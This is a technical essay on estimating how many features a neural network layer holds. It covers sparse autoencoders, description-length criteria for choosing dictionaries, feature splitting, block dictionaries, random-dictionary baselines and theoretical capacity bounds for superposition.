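The 2.32 bits are useful for computing description length. The Wax–Kailath rule encodes activations as Gaussian data, which takes two coefficients per input for the pentagon. If exactly one of the five features is active on each input, all equally often, a sparse code can use 2.32 bits to identify the active direction and then send one coefficient. At 8 bits per coefficient, the Gaussian code takes 16 bits per input and the sparse code takes 2.32 + 8 = 10.32 bits, a saving of 5.68 bits. The receiver also needs the dictionary, which takes 80 bits to send as two coordinates for each of the five directions. The total saving exceeds this after 15 inputs.

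Dictionaries of other sizes need more bits. If a direction is missing, the sender has to use two coefficients whenever the feature for that direction is active. If a sixth direction duplicates one of the five and each copy handles half of that feature's inputs, naming an entry takes more bits, while the coefficients take the same number as before.

| Directions | Naming, bits per input | Coefficients, bits per input | Dictionary, bits | Total for 1,000 inputs |
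|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 11.2 | 48 | 13,170 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 9.6 | 64 | 11,986 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 8 | 80 | 10,402 |
| 6 | 2.52 | 8 | 96 | 10,618 |

The description is shortest with five directions, so minimizing it gives the correct number of features in a layer with only two dimensions. This works because the candidate models now include sparse ones. If each input activated two of the five features, naming the pair would take 3.32 bits and the coefficients another 16, and the Gaussian code would be shorter.

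### Choosing an SAE by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to SAEs. If A of the m entries are active and each value takes B bits, the code for one activation vector takes at most about

A(B + log₂ m) bits

Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per value, the code takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 activations at the same precision takes 5,376. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, they calculate 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied log₂ m by 7 instead of adding 7 to it. Their formula gives 2,006, which is still longer than the SAE's code, even without counting the bits needed to send the dictionary.

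The comparison with 5,376 bits is too favourable to the SAE, which reproduces only 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, but the effect is large. With the same error, an ideal Gaussian code needs ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92, bits per dimension if all dimensions have equal variance, which is about 1,470 bits per token. Unequal variances would reduce this. The SAE's figure can also be reduced, to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the active entries doesn't matter. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the sparse code for GPT-2's activations is shorter than a Gaussian one.

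To choose among SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Set the largest acceptable reconstruction error.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary lengths and sparsities that meet this limit.
3. Round the code's values as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each entry's rounded values, and add the entropies up.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The procedure ignores the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which is reasonable with enough data. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary takes 134 million bits, or about 0.27 bits per token over 500 million tokens.

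On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description had dictionary entries that looked like pen strokes. Smaller dictionaries with more active entries contained dots and small fragments, and larger ones contained nearly complete digits. Strokes are a sensible set of parts, but nobody knows the true number of features in handwriting, so this result doesn't test whether the count is correct.

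Two later papers let training determine how many dictionary entries are used. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) and *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalize the largest value each entry takes anywhere in the data. An unused entry adds no penalty, so training tends to switch off entries that contribute little. The 2026 paper interprets the three terms of the loss as code lengths for the error, the coefficients and the dictionary. In the 2025 paper's test on small photographs, the method used fewer entries than ordinary sparse coding and rebuilt the images more accurately. The number of entries left in use is a better candidate for a feature count than a dictionary size fixed in advance, but it still depends on the penalty weights.

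### Dictionary length, penalty and seed

In Bal's experiments, the share of features that SAEs recovered depended heavily on their settings. Bal trained SAEs with 128 entries on a toy layer that represents 22 features in eight dimensions, and counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and some entry was at least 0.9. The SAEs recovered 15% of the features with λ = 0.003 and 77% with λ = 0.1. TopK SAEs recovered 11% with 13 active entries and 100% with four. The reconstruction error was 34 times as large with four active entries as with 13, so choosing the SAE with the lowest error would have meant choosing the one that recovered the fewest features.

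Description length is a better guide here. At 8 bits per value, four active entries out of 128 take at most 4 × (8 + 7) = 60 bits, slightly less than the 64 bits needed to send the eight activations directly. All of Bal's other settings take more than 64 bits. This comparison assumes the larger reconstruction error is acceptable, which someone still has to decide.

Results also vary with the random seed. With six active entries, Bal's TopK SAEs recovered 53% of the features on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across three runs. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Two dictionaries with different entries can still give the same F, so this variation casts more doubt on whether the entries are the network's features than on the count.

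Bereska and colleagues accept that the absolute count depends on the SAE and recommend comparing only networks analysed with the same settings. However, the same λ can have different effects in different layers. Doubling the activations and code values quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, which has the same effect as halving λ. Comparing counts between layers whose activations differ in size therefore requires rescaling the activations first.

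### What counts as one feature

Feature splitting makes it unclear what to count. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a large dictionary can have dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts. If every entry split into two equally active halves that never occurred together, F would double without any change in the network.

They propose description length as a test of whether a split is worthwhile. Suppose two on/off features are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, so both are active on 1%. Encoding them separately takes 0.938 bits per input. An SAE could instead use a single third entry for inputs where both are active. This reduces the average number of active entries from 0.20 to 0.19, so a rule that only minimizes that number would add the third entry, even though it lengthens the description to 0.954 bits. If the features were active together on 8% of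 inputs, with each still active on 10%, the third entry would shorten the description to 0.685 bits.

The preference comes from encoding each entry separately. A joint code would take the same number of bits with or without the third entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate encoding so that people can understand each feature on its own. Their criterion therefore partly measures convenience for the reader. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, an undated forum post, also proposes using description length to choose between SAE explanations of the same activations.

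Some features need more than one direction. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 represents the orientation of curves, which can be any angle around a circle. An ordinary SAE covers the circle with separate entries for different angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the entries into blocks, each of which spans a small subspace and switches on or off as a unit. One block covered every orientation, so orientation could count as one feature if we count blocks, or as many if we count the entries of an ordinary SAE.

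Blocks also take fewer bits to specify. With three directions per block, choosing 10 of 10,000 blocks takes 111 bits, while choosing the same 30 directions individually from 30,000 takes 338. Fel and colleagues compared complete descriptions, including the coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary. For DINOv3, a large image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary length and sparsity they tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used about three on average. These results may not carry over to language models, but they suggest that counting single directions substantially overestimates the number of features in DINOv3.

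### Dictionaries close to random

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active features per input. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary length and number of active entries. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Yet all four types explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore have the right length and reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

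The true features of real language models are unknown, so the paper compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. In one version, each dictionary direction had to stay within about 37° of a random starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well short descriptions of their dictionary entries predicted when those entries were active, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

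The restriction still lets a direction move much closer to a feature. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, and turning it by 37° can raise this to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the random directions fixed, the explained variance of one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning the directions helps. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Still, good scores on those tests are weak evidence that a dictionary's entries are the layer's features. A useful check would be to compute F for a dictionary of fixed random directions. If the result were similar to that for a learned dictionary, the count would reflect the dictionary more than the layer.

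### How many features a layer could hold

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be to store q features when at most A of them are active at once. Each feature has a value between −1 and 1, and a readout must recover every value to within ε for every combination of active features.

If the readout can be nonlinear, an established result from compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) gives exact recovery at a width of order

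A log(q/A)

If the readout must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order A² log q is enough, and that the width must be at least of order

(A²/log A) log(q/A)

The constants depend on ε, and the lower limit applies when ε is greater than √5 · A^(3/2)/√q. If no two directions of length 1 overlap by more than ε/A, the interference from A active features adds up to at most ε. Random directions achieve this at a width of order A² log q, so that width is sufficient.

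For a million features with at most ten active, the nonlinear formula gives a width of about 115. The two linear formulas give a minimum width of 500 and a sufficient width of 1,380. These figures were calculated with the unspecified constants set to 1, so only the general pattern is meaningful. If the maximum number of active features is fixed, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the width under either kind of readout. The bounds therefore allow very large numbers of features, but they don't estimate how many a trained layer stores.

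Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a nonlinearity such as ReLU to a linear readout, as an SAE's encoder does, doesn't raise the capacity much. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result for a ReLU readout is more favourable because it requires success only with high probability, not for every combination. An SAE may therefore read most inputs correctly at widths where it must fail on some.

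Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data may have been close to the limit. With 20 of 3,200 features active, A ln(q/A) is about 101, and their layer had 100 dimensions. TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so finding the directions was possible, but it could be easier in real layers with more dimensions per active feature.

### A feature list, a tolerance and a decoder

Shi and colleagues define superposition for a given set of features and a tolerance ε. The features are in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder explains at least 1 − ε of each feature's variance. They call the largest number of such features per dimension the packing degree. In the earlier example of two sparse features stored as a difference in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear decoder if ε is below one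 half.

The definition also assumes the feature directions are known. In a trained network, someone first has to propose which properties of the input are features and then estimate their directions. Activations alone are therefore not enough to establish superposition in this sense. F/p does not measure it directly either, because it involves no feature list, tolerance or test of recovery.

Bal tested GPT-2 Small with a list of 83 concepts and a published SAE for one layer. Seven concepts had a matching dictionary entry, and one of those entries never activated when its concept was present. A few entries were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The layer has 768 dimensions, so a list would need at least 769 recoverable features to show that the layer holds more features than dimensions.
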